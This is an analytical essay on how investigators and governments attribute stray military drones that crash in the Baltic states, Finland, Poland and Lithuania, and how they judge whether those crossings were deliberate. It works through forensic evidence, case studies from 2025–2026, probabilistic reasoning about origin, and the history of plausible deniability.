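A laboratory can find explosive residue on fragments even when the warhead is gone, which helps to show that the drone was armed. The residue seldom shows whose drone it was, because many armies use the same military explosives. The explosion that leaves the residue also destroys much of the other evidence.

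Debris found on a coast has another weakness as evidence, because it may have floated there. In September 2025, part of a foreign drone was found on the shore of Pärnu County in south-western Estonia. The Internal Security Service had no indication that the drone had entered Estonian airspace, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drone part recovered in Pärnu County, Estonia*. ERR News' *'Foreign' drone fragment found in southwestern Estonia* reported that parts of a Gerbera had washed ashore near Ventspils in Latvia on 18 September. Examiners in such cases may know exactly what the drone was but not whether it crossed a border in the air.

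### Memory chips and SIM cards

The autopilot's memory may be the most useful part of a wreck. If the waypoints are still stored there, they can show where the drone was going, and a flight log may also show where it took off and when its navigation began to fail.

In 2014, South Korean investigators used flight data stored in three small crashed drones to determine that all three had taken off from North Korea and were programmed to return there. North Korea rejected the finding, but a launch point recorded in a drone's memory is much harder to explain away than a foreign engine or paint.

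The technique also has civilian uses. Mandrenko (2024), in a thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, developed ways to reconstruct a crashed drone's flight from its recorded data, including motor data. The thesis focused mainly on drones that criminals use to carry illicit cargo.

Military attack drones are less likely to yield a useful flight log. Their operators never expect to get them back, so they have little use for a detailed one. The waypoints may be encrypted or stored in memory that is erased when the power fails, and a warhead can destroy the chip. If someone had spoofed the drone's navigation signals, its log would contain false positions, so examiners would have to check it against radar tracks or the crash site before relying on it.

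Some drones also carry a SIM card, which lets them use mobile phone networks. Polish investigators found Polish SIM cards in some of the Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025, according to BlackSeaNews. If a card connected during the flight, the phone company's records show when it connected and which mast it used, which can give investigators a partial track that doesn't depend on radar. The seller's records may show who bought the card, though a buyer can use a false name or an intermediary.

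### Known strikes and the owner's word

Officials often judge a drone's origin by what else was happening at the time. When several unidentified drones entered Estonia on the night of 30–31 March 2026, a military spokesman, Colonel Uku Arold, pointed out that Ukraine had been attacking Russian territory near the Baltic Sea and said that several drones had probably gone off course (European Pravda, *Pieces of unidentified drone found in Estonia*, 2026).

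Timing is good evidence that a stray drone is Ukrainian, because most nights with strays over the Baltic are also nights with Ukrainian attacks nearby. But a Russian decoy or a smuggler's drone that crossed during a Ukrainian attack would have the same timing. Timing is even less informative on nights when Russia and Ukraine both launch large attacks.

A statement by the suspected owner, especially an admission, can be stronger evidence. Governments seldom gain by admitting that their armed drone has crashed in a friendly country, so Ukraine's apology to Finland in March 2026 was good evidence that the drones were Ukrainian. Ukraine's claim that Russian electronic warfare was the "most likely cause", quoted by DW, deserved more caution because it reduced Ukraine's share of the blame. A denial is weaker evidence, since a government could issue one whether or not the drone was its own.

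Even an honest owner may not know whether a stray drone was its own. If Ukraine launches a hundred drones and forty fail to reach their targets, it may have no way to tell which of them came down in Estonia. It can compare wreckage with its production records, but only if enough survives.

### The Tartu County drone

Estonia's first find of a foreign drone on its territory shows how much investigators can establish from good evidence. On 24 August 2025, a drone came down in a field near Koruste in Tartu County, about 75 km from the Russian border. A farmer found pieces of it near a crater at about three o'clock the next afternoon, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone reportedly crashes in Estonian field after Russian GPS jamming*.

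LRT's *Suspected Ukrainian drone wreck found in Estonia* (2025) reports the preliminary view of Margo Palloson, the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, a day after the wreck was found. He said there was reason to believe that it was a Ukrainian drone aimed at Russia, and that Russia had diverted it by GPS jamming and other electronic means. The service had not yet finished examining the debris.

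The timing supported his account of where the drone came from. RBC-Ukraine reported that Ukraine attacked targets in Russia's Leningrad region, including Ust-Luga, on 24 August. It also reported that Estonian border police saw another drone over Lake Peipus that day, and that this drone crashed on the Russian side.

ComplexDiscovery describes the investigators' evidence, drawing on reports by the Estonian broadcaster ERR. Experts examined the debris and found residue from the kind of explosives that attack drones carry. Residents handed over recordings of the drone in flight and of the explosion. From the available evidence, investigators concluded that the drone had probably flown from Russian airspace into Latvia and then on a straight course into Estonia, arriving at about 4:45 a.m.

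Prosecutors closed the case in December 2025. The evidence indicated that the drone was of Ukrainian origin, and investigators found no sign that anyone had aimed it at Estonia. They could not establish its exact route or whose actions had brought it there. State prosecutor Triinu Olev-Aas said investigators had taken every step available to them. She said collecting more evidence would require legal assistance from Russia, and such cooperation was not functioning. The case can reopen if new evidence appears.

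The final result was narrower than Palloson's first statement, because four months of work supported what he had said about origin but did not establish that Russian jamming was the cause. The straight course doesn't help much, since a spoofed drone and a faulty one can both fly straight. Russian radar tracks and jammer logs might have shown whether it was spoofing or a fault, but Russia would have had to hand them over, and investigators would have had to decide whether to trust them.

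### The Auvere drone

Investigators could not establish the origin of the drone that hit the Auvere power station in Estonia. At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March 2026, it flew in from Russia, hit the station's chimney and exploded, hurting nobody. Prosecutor General Astrid Asi said that, on current information, nobody had aimed the drone at Estonia, according to Valga Municipality's *A lost drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant*.

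The same day, Andrus Merilo, the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, said it was probably an attack drone or a decoy. The ERR News article *EDF commander* described it as part of a Ukrainian attack on Ust-Luga, and Reuters and OSW also called it Ukrainian.

Estonia opened a criminal case for causing an explosion after the Auvere drone incident. Investigators considered whether the drone was a stray Ukrainian one, consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned an examination of the remains. The prosecutor's office closed the case on 23 October. State prosecutor Gardi Anderson said the collision and explosion had destroyed so much of the drone that investigators could not reliably determine its origin from the surviving parts, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026), which relays a report by ERR. The office found no grounds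 to believe the incident was a deliberate attack on Estonia, and it can reopen the case if new evidence emerges.

The drone was still most likely Ukrainian. InternetUA reported that Ukraine attacked Russia in three waves that night and that several other drones also entered Estonia. The Latvian military said the drone that crashed in Latvia the same morning was Ukrainian. But prosecutors needed evidence that tied this particular drone to Ukraine, and the explosion had apparently destroyed that evidence.

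Finland had better physical evidence. One of the four drones it found in March and April 2026 had probably exploded in the air, but the other three were intact enough for the authorities to destroy them in controlled detonations, according to Kurs' *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs*. On 9 September the police and border guard announced that all four were Ukrainian, had carried explosives and had not been aimed at Finland. They said strong satellite navigation jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had caused the drones to stray, as Lehto (2026) reported in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*.

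That finding on cause went further than either Estonian investigation, and it fits the way a jammed drone drifts with the wind. But the announcement cited jamming detected in the area at the time, not data from inside the drones, so the public evidence for the cause is good but circumstantial.

### Combining the evidence

Investigators with only weak findings need a way to combine them with what they already know. Suppose that nine in ten stray drones in a region are Ukrainian, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the latest one is Ukrainian before anyone examines it. Then a technician finds a part that is three times as likely to turn up in a Russian drone as in a Ukrainian one.

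The rule for updating the odds is:

odds after the finding = odds before it × (chance of the finding if the drone is Ukrainian ÷ chance of the finding if it is Russian)

The odds are now 9 × 1/3 = 3, or 3 to 1. The drone is still probably Ukrainian, but the probability has fallen from 90% to 75%. A newspaper that reported only the "Russian part" would lead most readers to think the drone was Russian.

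The same calculation shows why components used by both sides are weak evidence of origin. If 80% of Russian drones and 60% of Ukrainian ones contain a certain chip, finding it lowers the odds of a Ukrainian origin only from 9 to 1 to 6.75 to 1, a probability of about 87%. To make a Russian origin more likely than not, the technician would need findings that, taken together, were more than nine times as likely in a Russian drone as in a Ukrainian one.

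Investigators can multiply the odds in this way only if the findings are independent. A second part that was also three times as likely to appear in a Russian drone as in a Ukrainian one would bring the odds to even. But if both parts came from the same ready-made circuit board, the second would add no new evidence. Similarly, if investigators chose odds of 9 to 1 because Ukraine was attacking nearby at the time, they can't count the attack again as new evidence.

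The starting odds are often the weakest part of the calculation. They depend on which border the drone crossed and on earlier identifications that may have relied on similar assumptions. If officials label every unidentified drone Ukrainian because most earlier ones were, the record will make the next identification look more certain than it is.

### The object over Varėna

At 4:05 a.m. on 13 September 2026, Lithuanian radars detected an object near Varėna, in the south of the country, that had apparently come from Belarus. It spent about 20 minutes over Lithuania, flying 60–70 km before it entered the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Residents also heard it. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says drone likely crossed airspace into Kaliningrad* (2026) quotes Vilmantas Vitkauskas, head of the National Crisis Management Centre, calling it "most likely an unmanned aircraft". The military said it had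 too little information to determine exactly what it was.

Those figures imply a speed of about 180–210 km/h, which fits a propeller-driven attack drone or decoy. Vitkauskas did not rule out a smuggling drone, and Lithuania had detected 22 of those since the start of the month. Many smuggling drones are slower, which makes that explanation somewhat less likely, but the distance and time are too approximate to exclude it.

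The next day Vitkauskas said the object was probably not a stray Ukrainian drone. One reason was that Belarus and Russia had shown virtually no reaction, and he thought a Ukrainian drone over Belarus would probably have prompted reports and discussion there.

In principle, Belarus's silence about a drone is evidence that it was Russian, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably Belarus comments on Ukrainian drones that cross its territory. Suppose Belarus publicly mentions 60% of those drones within a day and never mentions Russian ones. Silence after a day is then 2.5 times as likely if the drone is Russian. If investigators start with odds of 9 to 1 that the drone is Ukrainian, the silence lowers those odds to 3.6 to 1, or a 78% probability. Belarus would have to mention at least 89% of Ukrainian drones for its silence to make a Ukrainian origin less likely than not.

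Starting odds of 9 to 1 were probably too high for Varėna. The object came from Belarus and left for Kaliningrad, which is an odd path for a drone bound for the Gulf of Finland. Two days later, the Russian Gerbera that an Italian jet shot down over Lithuania also arrived through Belarus. With lower starting odds, Vitkauskas's conclusion is reasonable. But we can't tell from Belarus's silence whether the drone was Russian or a smuggler's, since Belarus might say nothing about either, and its air defences may have missed the object.

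### Latvia's two drones

In November 2026, Latvia's military assessed the likely origin of two drones without wreckage from either. It said that the drone that entered Latvia on 1 November was probably a Russian Geran, which flew back into Russia, and that the one that entered on 2 November was probably Ukrainian. The second drone had crashed in Latvia, but searchers had not found it when EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026) appeared on 3 November. Officials could not immediately say whether the first drone was armed.

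The report gives no reasons for either assessment. The military may have had radar tracks, infrared images or intercepted signals that it preferred not to publish. The assessment of the second drone is easier to accept without published evidence, because most strays in the region have been Ukrainian. If the starting odds are 9 to 1 that a stray is Ukrainian, calling the first drone "probably" Russian would require evidence more than nine times as likely with a Russian drone as with a Ukrainian one. A clear image of a Geran's delta wing could be strong enough, but speed and heading alone probably would not be.

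Searchers may still find the second drone, and its debris would test the military's judgement. The first left nothing in Latvia to examine.

### How long an identification takes

Officials can sometimes identify a drone's type within minutes if a pilot sees it clearly, or within a day if the wreckage is in good condition. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official at Latvia's defence ministry, says a thorough attribution can take several days, according to ComplexDiscovery. Formal investigations take months and don't always produce an answer.

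| Case | Time from incident to finding | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia, 25 March 2026 | same day | Ukrainian, from debris | Latvian National Armed Forces |
| Latvia, 1 and 2 November 2026 | within two days | likely Russian and likely Ukrainian, without wreckage | EconoTimes |
| Tartu County, August 2025 | about four months | evidence of Ukrainian origin, cause not established | ComplexDiscovery |
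| Finland, March and April 2026 | over five months for the first drones | Ukrainian, diverted by jamming and wind | Lehto |
| Auvere, March 2026 | about seven months | origin not established | Daily Baltic |
| Copenhagen Airport, September 2025 | about nine months | drones neither confirmed nor ruled out | Jeppesen and Rasmussen |
| Poland, September 2025 | about 13 months | Russian drones, no culprits identified | BlackSeaNews |

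Investigators in the long cases also had harder questions to answer. Polish military prosecutors closed their case because they couldn't establish who was personally responsible for the incursion. That result casts no doubt on the drones' Russian origin. In the Finnish case, Ukraine acknowledged the drones within days, and much of the remaining work was to determine what had caused the incursions and whether anyone was criminally liable.

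Some of the delay comes from how governments store evidence. Eva Sula, an Estonian defence adviser who works on linking military systems, told ERR that an Estonian radar, a Latvian sensor, an aircraft under NATO command and a civilian agency may each hold a different part of the evidence. Faster sharing could speed up the first few days of an investigation, but it would not have supplied the fragments missing at Auvere or the Russian records that the Tartu County investigators lacked.

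## How can anyone tell whether a crossing was deliberate?

Wreckage can show who built a drone, and the drone's memory may show where its crew sent it, but neither shows whether anyone wanted it to end up in a third country. The best evidence of intent would be an order or a record of what a jamming crew was trying to do, but the countries where drones come down rarely get either. Officials and analysts therefore infer intent from the flight, and they often disagree because they start from different explanations of why drones cross borders.

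### Four explanations

Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, believes Russia sends its own drones across on purpose to test defences. A week after the September 2025 incursion, he said that the "Kremlin wanted to test the readiness of NATO allies", according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. Russia could learn from such a test which radars pick up a small drone, how soon jets take off and how firmly allies back each other afterwards. *Russia's drone incursions* (2025), a comment from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also calls the incursion a test of Poland, Europe and NATO, but in the sense that a weak response would embolden Russia. That could be true whether or not Moscow planned the incursion.

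Ukraine's government says Russia deliberately diverts stray Ukrainian drones into NATO territory. Foreign minister Andrii Sybiha blamed the crossings of March 2026 on "conscious and deliberate actions by Russia", Daily Maverick (2026) reported. In May a Ukrainian official said Russia was spoofing drones so they hit the Baltic states instead of Russian targets, according to Höller (2026) in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*.

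Some Baltic officials say Russia is, or may be, deliberately directing Ukrainian drones into NATO territory. On 19 May 2026, after a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia, foreign minister Margus Tsahkna called such incidents "a direct consequence of Russia's war and provocations", as quoted in Veridica's *Did Ukraine intentionally violate NATO airspace*. That would be true even if nobody had steered the drone. Three days later he said Russia was directing the drones deliberately, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is "directing" Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). Asta Skaisgirytė, an adviser to Lithuania's president, said only that this was possible.

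Supporters of this explanation point to Russia's motive. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace. What Can be Done?* (2026) quotes Justina Budginaite-Froehly of the Atlantic Council, who says Russia wants people in the Baltic states to ask whether supporting Ukraine is bringing the war into their skies. The motive is plausible, but Russia would benefit in the same way from an accidental crossing.

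Many Western officials and analysts treat the crossings as accidental by-products of the jamming that protects Russian sites. Kohv argues that Russia has too little conventional air defence for the number of drones Ukraine now sends, so it relies heavily on electronic warfare. On this view, a jamming crew wants to keep drones away from a port and doesn't much care where they come down. Finland's investigators blamed jamming and wind for the drones that landed there, and Estonian prosecutors found no sign that anyone had aimed the Tartu County or Auvere drones at Estonia. The same explanation can apply to Russian drones, which Ukrainian jamming can throw off course.

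The fourth explanation puts more responsibility on Ukraine. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters in May 2026 that Ukraine was deliberately flying drones close to the Baltic states' border with Russia and using it as a kind of shield, because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory and risk a direct confrontation. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said it chose flight paths that minimise any threat to its Baltic allies, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). If the Swedish source is right, Ukraine doesn't want its drones to cross the border but accepts a higher risk that they will in return for a better chance of reaching the target.

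There is little public evidence for the shield claim, which rests on one anonymous source and no published tracks. Estonian forces watched drones fly parallel to the border on 1 September 2026, but Ust-Luga is so close to Estonia that almost any route to it from the south ends near the border. Drones that followed the border for hundreds of kilometres further south would be better evidence, although their crews might just be avoiding Russian air defences. Estonian officials have told Kyiv that they expect it to control its drones better, so they seem to think Ukraine has some choice about where the drones fly.

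More than one explanation can apply to the same drone. Ukraine may route it near the border, and Russia may then jam it to protect a port. Different explanations can also apply to different drones on the same night.

### What each explanation predicts

Analysts mostly look at how many drones crossed, how deep they went, how steadily they flew, what they carried, how much fuel they had, what else was happening that night, and whether the crossings recur.

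| Sign | Russia tests defences | Russia diverts Ukrainian drones | By-product of jamming | Ukraine routes drones along the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in one night | often many | one or many, depending on how many accept the false signal | one or many, for the same reason | few |
| Depth | deep, or as far as a chosen site | any | mostly shallow, sometimes deep | mostly shallow |
| Course | steady, with turns at waypoints | steady, or bending as the false signal changes | steady, drifting or circling | parallel to the border, with brief crossings |
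| Payload | often nothing, or a camera | a warhead meant for Russia | whatever the attack called for | a warhead meant for Russia |
| Fuel | enough to go well beyond any target in Ukraine | whatever Ukraine loaded | enough for the planned target | enough for the border route |
| Timing | any night, though a large attack gives cover | nights of Ukrainian attacks | nights of attacks by either side | nights of Ukrainian attacks |
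| Repetition | in bursts that may stop after NATO responds | may include drones that threaten nothing nearby | rises and falls with the attacks | continues until Ukraine moves its routes |

Timing is much better evidence of a stray drone's origin than of anyone's intent. On the night of 10–11 November 2026, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states while Ukrainian drones set fire to the port area at Ust-Luga, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). The attack makes it likely that the stray drones were Ukrainian. But the timing doesn't help to establish whether the cause was deliberate diversion, protective jamming or a risky route, because it is equally likely under all three explanations.

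Spoofed and faulty drones can fly straight, so a steady course doesn't prove that a crossing was deliberate. A turn is more informative, especially if it takes the drone off any sensible route to its target and towards an air base.

A drone's payload is also ambiguous evidence of intent. An armed drone is more dangerous, and people tend to see it as more hostile. Its warhead shows that the crew wanted to destroy something, but on most nights the obvious target is in Ukraine or Russia. A state that wanted to test a neighbour's defences without killing anyone might prefer an empty decoy, but Russia also routinely sends empty decoys into Ukraine, so an empty drone isn't strong evidence of a test.

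### Poland, 9–10 September 2025

The first drone crossed into Poland at about 11:30 p.m. on 9 September, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, and the last at about 6:30 the next morning. NATO jets shot some of them down, and a missile fired at one hit a house instead.

The drone count rose as the investigation went on. *Poland united and determined after Russian drone incursion* (Lepiarz, 2025) reported 19 drones the next day. In November, Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* (2025) put the count at 23, out of several hundred Russian drones that had flown towards Poland. By March 2026 investigators had debris from 24 places, including a device found in a mine near Konin, according to European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026). The final count was more than 30 drones in 27 places, and prosecutors have kept three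 of those places secret.

Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the findings. The drones were Gerberas. Their flight paths showed that they took off from mobile launchers in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied Ukraine, and that several crossed Belarus on the way. One reached Mniszków in central Poland, 300 km from the Belarusian border, and another came down at Oleśno in the north, about 80 km from Kaliningrad. The drones that were not shot down fell when they ran out of fuel.

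Governments disagreed at once about what Russia had meant to do. Sikorski and his Lithuanian and Ukrainian counterparts called it a "deliberate and coordinated strike". Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland and that the drones it had used could fly no more than 700 km. Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course, that its forces had shot some down, and that it had exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania. President Donald Trump said the incursion "could have been a mistake". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said Russia had certainly launched the drones on purpose, but that it was unclear whether it had aimed them at Poland.

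NATO ambassadors held the Article 4 consultation on 10 September without having to agree on Russia's intent. Two days later NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the incursion was "reckless" and "unacceptable" whatever Russia had intended.

The number of drones can help show whether a crossing was deliberate. FIIA notes that earlier episodes had involved one or two drones. If two drones would stray on average on a night like this, each independently of the others, the chance of 19 or more straying is less than one in a trillion. Russia may have sent many more drones than usual towards the border that night, but even with an average of ten strays, the chance of 19 or more is under 1 per cent.

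*2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland* quotes Justin Bronk of the think tank RUSI and Justin Crump of the risk consultancy Sibylline, who called the incursion "almost certainly a deliberate act" because of its scale. The scale rules out a coincidence of many separate faults, but a single cause, such as a strong jammer or spoofer in western Ukraine, could have disrupted many drones at once.

**Depth.** A Ukrainian government agency argued against jamming as a common cause, noting that some drones went up to 100 km into Poland, "far beyond the range of Ukrainian electronic warfare systems" (quoted in Chronicle.lu's *Ukraine says Russia drone incursion part of pressure plan against West*). The argument is reasonable, because a drone that leaves the jammed area should turn back towards its route. At a Gerbera's usual speed, the drone that reached Mniszków would have needed nearly two hours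 to fly 300 km.

The argument fails if a drone's receiver or antenna no longer works, or if the drone flies from one jammed area into another. Interference from Kaliningrad could have affected the drone at Oleśno, but it's hard to believe that the same thing happened to more than a dozen drones spread over five Polish provinces.

**Fuel.** Mniszków is nearly 800 km in a straight line from the closest part of the Bryansk region, and farther from the other launch areas. That is about a third more than the usual public estimate of 600 km for a Gerbera's range, so either the estimate is too low or this drone carried extra fuel. If the Polish findings about the launch areas are right, the Russian ministry's figure of 700 km is also too low for this drone.

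Extra fuel doesn't prove that a crossing was deliberate, though, because a decoy would also need it to reach Lviv by a roundabout route. Lviv, a frequent Russian target, is about 70 km from Poland and around 600 km from the Bryansk region.

**Payload.** Prosecutors first described the recovered drones as unarmed decoys. In November, Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz said the incursion had been more dangerous than that because some of the drones carried explosives. According to Rzeczpospolita, the final findings were that the great majority had neither a warhead nor explosives, and that nobody will learn what the drones NATO shot down were carrying. The Ukrainian agency took the use of Gerberas to mean that Russia did not intend to hit anything. A mostly unarmed group suits a test better than an attack, but it also looks like an ordinary group of decoys.

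The Polish SIM cards in some of the drones are the main evidence for reconnaissance. UNITED24 Media's *What were Russian Gerbera drones really looking for in Poland* also maps the crash sites. Five are along a line between Biała Podlaska and Parczew, an area with three major roads, and another is near Stalowa Wola, a centre of the arms industry.

Neither the Polish SIM cards nor the map of crash sites is strong evidence that the crossing was deliberate. The Ukrainian website Defense Express had reported Polish SIM cards in Russian drones since July, so Russia didn't fit them only for this raid, and a Polish card can in principle roam on Ukrainian networks. The map would be stronger evidence if the crash sites were closer to roads and factories than randomly chosen places in eastern Poland. Drones that run out of fuel also come down wherever they happen to be.

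Poland has not had another incursion on the scale of the one in September 2025. Ukrinform's *Moscow currently has no plans to attack Baltic states* reports that, according to Kaupo Rosin, the head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, Russia adjusted its drones' flight paths over Ukraine to reduce the risk of incidents after NATO countries responded to earlier ones. Russia might have done this because it had finished a test or because an accident had alarmed it. Either way, the change suggests that Russia could have kept its drones further from the border in September 2025 and chose not to.

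Together, the signs make a deliberate crossing more likely than an accident, mainly because so many drones flew so far into Poland. Recklessness is harder to rule out. A decoy has no target, so its crew has to decide where the flight ends, and careless planners may have let the decoys fly west until they ran out of fuel. If any of the drones' memory survived, the stored waypoints could show whether the crews had programmed locations in Poland.

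Military prosecutors in Lublin closed the case in October 2026 without identifying a culprit and kept their conclusion about the motive in the classified part of the file. According to Rzeczpospolita's sources, investigators lean towards the view that Russia released the drones to check Polish procedures and to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. Decoys flown over Ukraine normally serve the second aim too, so only the first requires Russia to have wanted the drones in Poland.

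### Lithuania, July 2025 and September 2026

The Gerbera drone that entered Lithuania from Belarus on 28 July 2025 had more suspicious features than most single drones. It passed over Vilnius and crashed on the Gaižiūnai military training ground, about 100 km from the border, carrying two kilograms of explosives. Searchers found it four days later. Another drone from Belarus had crashed just inside Lithuania on 10 July.

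The drone's route over Vilnius and a military training ground fits either a deliberate flight or an accident. A planner might choose those places for a test or a reconnaissance flight, but Vilnius is close to the border, and a drone that strayed across nearby and kept flying north-west would pass over them too. The drone's two kilograms of explosive were a small fraction of a Geran-2's warhead, which made it a poor weapon for attacking a training ground. If Russia was testing Lithuania's air defences, it learned that nobody shot the drone down. It would have learned the same from an accident, so the lack of a shootdown is little evidence of intent.

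The July case remains unresolved because it involved one drone and no track has been published. The second crossing within three weeks makes a deliberate flight slightly more likely, but it would also be expected if Russia had begun sending more of its drones through Belarus.

On 15 September 2026, soon after midnight, another armed Gerbera entered from Belarus, and an Italian jet shot it down near the village of Pratkūnai, between Kaunas and Kaišiadorys. The site is close to the Kruonis hydroelectric plant (Jakubauskas, 2026, *Lietuvoje numuštas rusiškas dronas*). Defence minister Robertas Kaunas said that the debris would show whether the drone was Russian and "possibly a provocation" (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*). Debris can settle only the first point, because a drone sent to Lithuania on purpose may be physically identical to one that got lost.

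The next day, President Gitanas Nausėda said that Ukrainian electronic warfare had probably diverted a Russian drone "intended for Ukraine" (The Moscow Times, *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine*, 2026). He added that it was probably not a deliberate act against Lithuania (Jakučionis, *Gitanas Nausėda*, 2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) describes the information behind this assessment as preliminary. The defence minister was still asking people not to speculate that day because the investigation was unfinished (Lrytas, *Kaunas is the ongoing investigation into the downed drone*, 2026).

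Nausėda's explanation is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian agency's argument about Poland, which was that drones 100 km beyond the border are out of reach of Ukrainian jamming, so their crossings must be deliberate. Pratkūnai is more than 300 km north of Ukraine, about two hours' flight for a Gerbera, so by that argument this crossing was deliberate too. If Ukrainian jamming can in fact send a drone that far, through Belarus and into Lithuania, depth is weaker evidence against Russia in the Polish case.

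Both positions can be true if long accidental flights are possible but rare. One drone in central Lithuania could then be an accident, while more than 30 in Poland on the same night would still need another explanation. Nausėda may also have had radar data from earlier in the drone's flight, which would be better evidence than where it ended up.

An explosive on board is weak evidence that a drone's crossing was deliberate. Polish authorities recovered a Russian Gerbera 2 drone with a working fragmentation warhead from the Baltic coast near Jarosławiec, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Przenosił materiały wybuchowe. Ładunek rosyjskiego drona wysadzono na plaży* (2026). As Russia arms more of the Gerberas it uses against Ukraine, more of those that stray by accident will be armed.

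The object over Varėna on 13 September, the drone on the Polish coast and the one near Pratkūnai were all reported within three days, but only the Pratkūnai drone is known to be a Russian drone that flew into a NATO country on those days. Nobody has identified the object over Varėna, and the drone on the coast may have drifted in the sea for some time, so the three reports may not reflect a burst of crossings.

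### Why diversion and by-product look the same

Suppose a transmitter near Ust-Luga sends a false signal that shifts northbound drones 30 km west. A drone whose planned route was 20 km east of the Estonian border then enters Estonia. The transmitter's crew may have chosen that signal to protect the port or to put an armed drone in Estonia. The signal, track, flight log and wreckage would be the same in both cases, so even a perfect examination of the drone couldn't show which the crew intended.

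The fact that stray drones keep turning up in NATO countries is weak evidence that Russia sends them there deliberately. Even if Russia only wanted to protect its ports, it might not push drones east as often as west. A crew defending Ust-Luga has good reason to push them west, since an error in the other direction would send them towards St Petersburg. The reported cases are also a biased sample. Estonia and Latvia find only the drones that reach them, while a drone pushed east crashes in Russia, where officials may count it as shot down or not mention it.

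Russian transmitter logs would be much better evidence because they would show when a transmitter was on and what false positions it sent. A crew protecting a port would probably start transmitting as drones approached and stop when the attack ended. If the logs showed a crew following one drone and adjusting the signal until the drone was over the border, port defence would be a poor explanation.

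Intercepted orders could settle the matter more directly, and Ukraine says it has similar evidence. "We have intelligence about Russia deliberately doing this," Heorhii Tykhyi, the foreign ministry's spokesman, told Reuters in May 2026. In the same article, a Ukrainian military source said a "serious" investigation was under way into how Russia was making the drones veer off course. Both statements could be true, because an intercepted order might reveal the aim but not the method. But the source's comment suggests that Ukraine's military did not yet understand what was happening to its drones, and other governments would need to see the intelligence before they could weigh it.

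A third kind of evidence would be crossings that continue when nothing nearby needs protection. For Ukrainian drones, this would mean that a spoofer pushed a drone bound for a distant target over the border from a place with no port, refinery or base to defend. A pause in attacks on the ports wouldn't be a good test, because it would leave few drones in the area to divert. For Russian drones, the evidence would be a crossing far from any target in Ukraine, on a night when Ukrainian jamming could not have been the cause. The probable Geran that entered Latvia on 1 November 2026 and flew back into Russia might qualify, since Latvia is more than 400 km from Ukraine, but the Latvian military hasn't published the drone's track.

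Ukraine holds some of the missing evidence. On 18 October 2026 an armed drone entered Lithuania from Poland, an unusual direction, and crashed in Pasvalys district. Prime Minister Mindaugas Sinkevičius said it was probably Ukrainian, partly because Ukraine had reported losing contact with a drone during an attack, according to Daily Baltic's *Sinkevičius says drone that crashed in Lithuania carried explosives* (2026). A record of the last contact could show where the drone's problems began and whether Russia had a site nearby to protect. The planned route would show how close to the border Ukraine had meant the drone to fly, which would help test the Swedish source's claim.

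## How do governments deny responsibility or shift it to others?

A government may have reasons not to disclose whose drone crossed a border, or why. The state that launched it may fear retaliation or embarrassment, while the state where it came down may want to protect a friendly government or stay out of a war.

Plausible deniability means arranging or using an act so that those responsible can credibly deny it. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) traces the classic version to a 1948 directive of the US National Security Council. The directive required officials to plan covert operations so that outsiders would not see that the government was responsible, and the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if someone uncovered them.

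Cormac and Aldrich argue that few large operations met that standard. American newspapers reported on the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. When Britain fought a supposedly secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen, President Nasser of Egypt sent the people running it a Christmas card. A government can thus refuse to acknowledge an act that is obvious to everyone. British officials in 1964 called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it. They called it "deniable" if there might be decent evidence of Britain's part, but ministers thought they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

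A denial can be useful even when nobody believes it, because an open admission would make condemnation and retaliation more likely. Cormac and Aldrich add that ambiguity slows down an organisation like NATO, whose members have to agree on what happened before they act together.

*Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) explains why a government's adversary may help conceal its involvement in a war. The CIA knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American pilots in the Korean War. Its reports from the winter of 1951–52 estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Washington still kept the secret for decades, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of the book. Carson argues that silence kept the war limited, because exposure would have brought domestic demands for retaliation and each government might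 have misread how far the other meant to go.

This argument applies only partly to stray drones. Few Americans could see the Soviet pilots, but a drone over Latvia sets off phone alerts and people film it. Winter-Levy notes that smartphones and commercial satellite images have made covert action harder to hide, and that Carson has little to say about the consequences. Governments can still avoid acknowledging intent. NATO's secretary general called the September 2025 incursion into Poland reckless whether or not Russia had intended it, which let him condemn it without committing the alliance to calling it an attack.

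### Accidents as cover

A state that deliberately sends a drone over a neighbour's border can claim it was an accident, because real accidents happen every few days and look much the same. Cold War planners had to invent a cover story for each operation.

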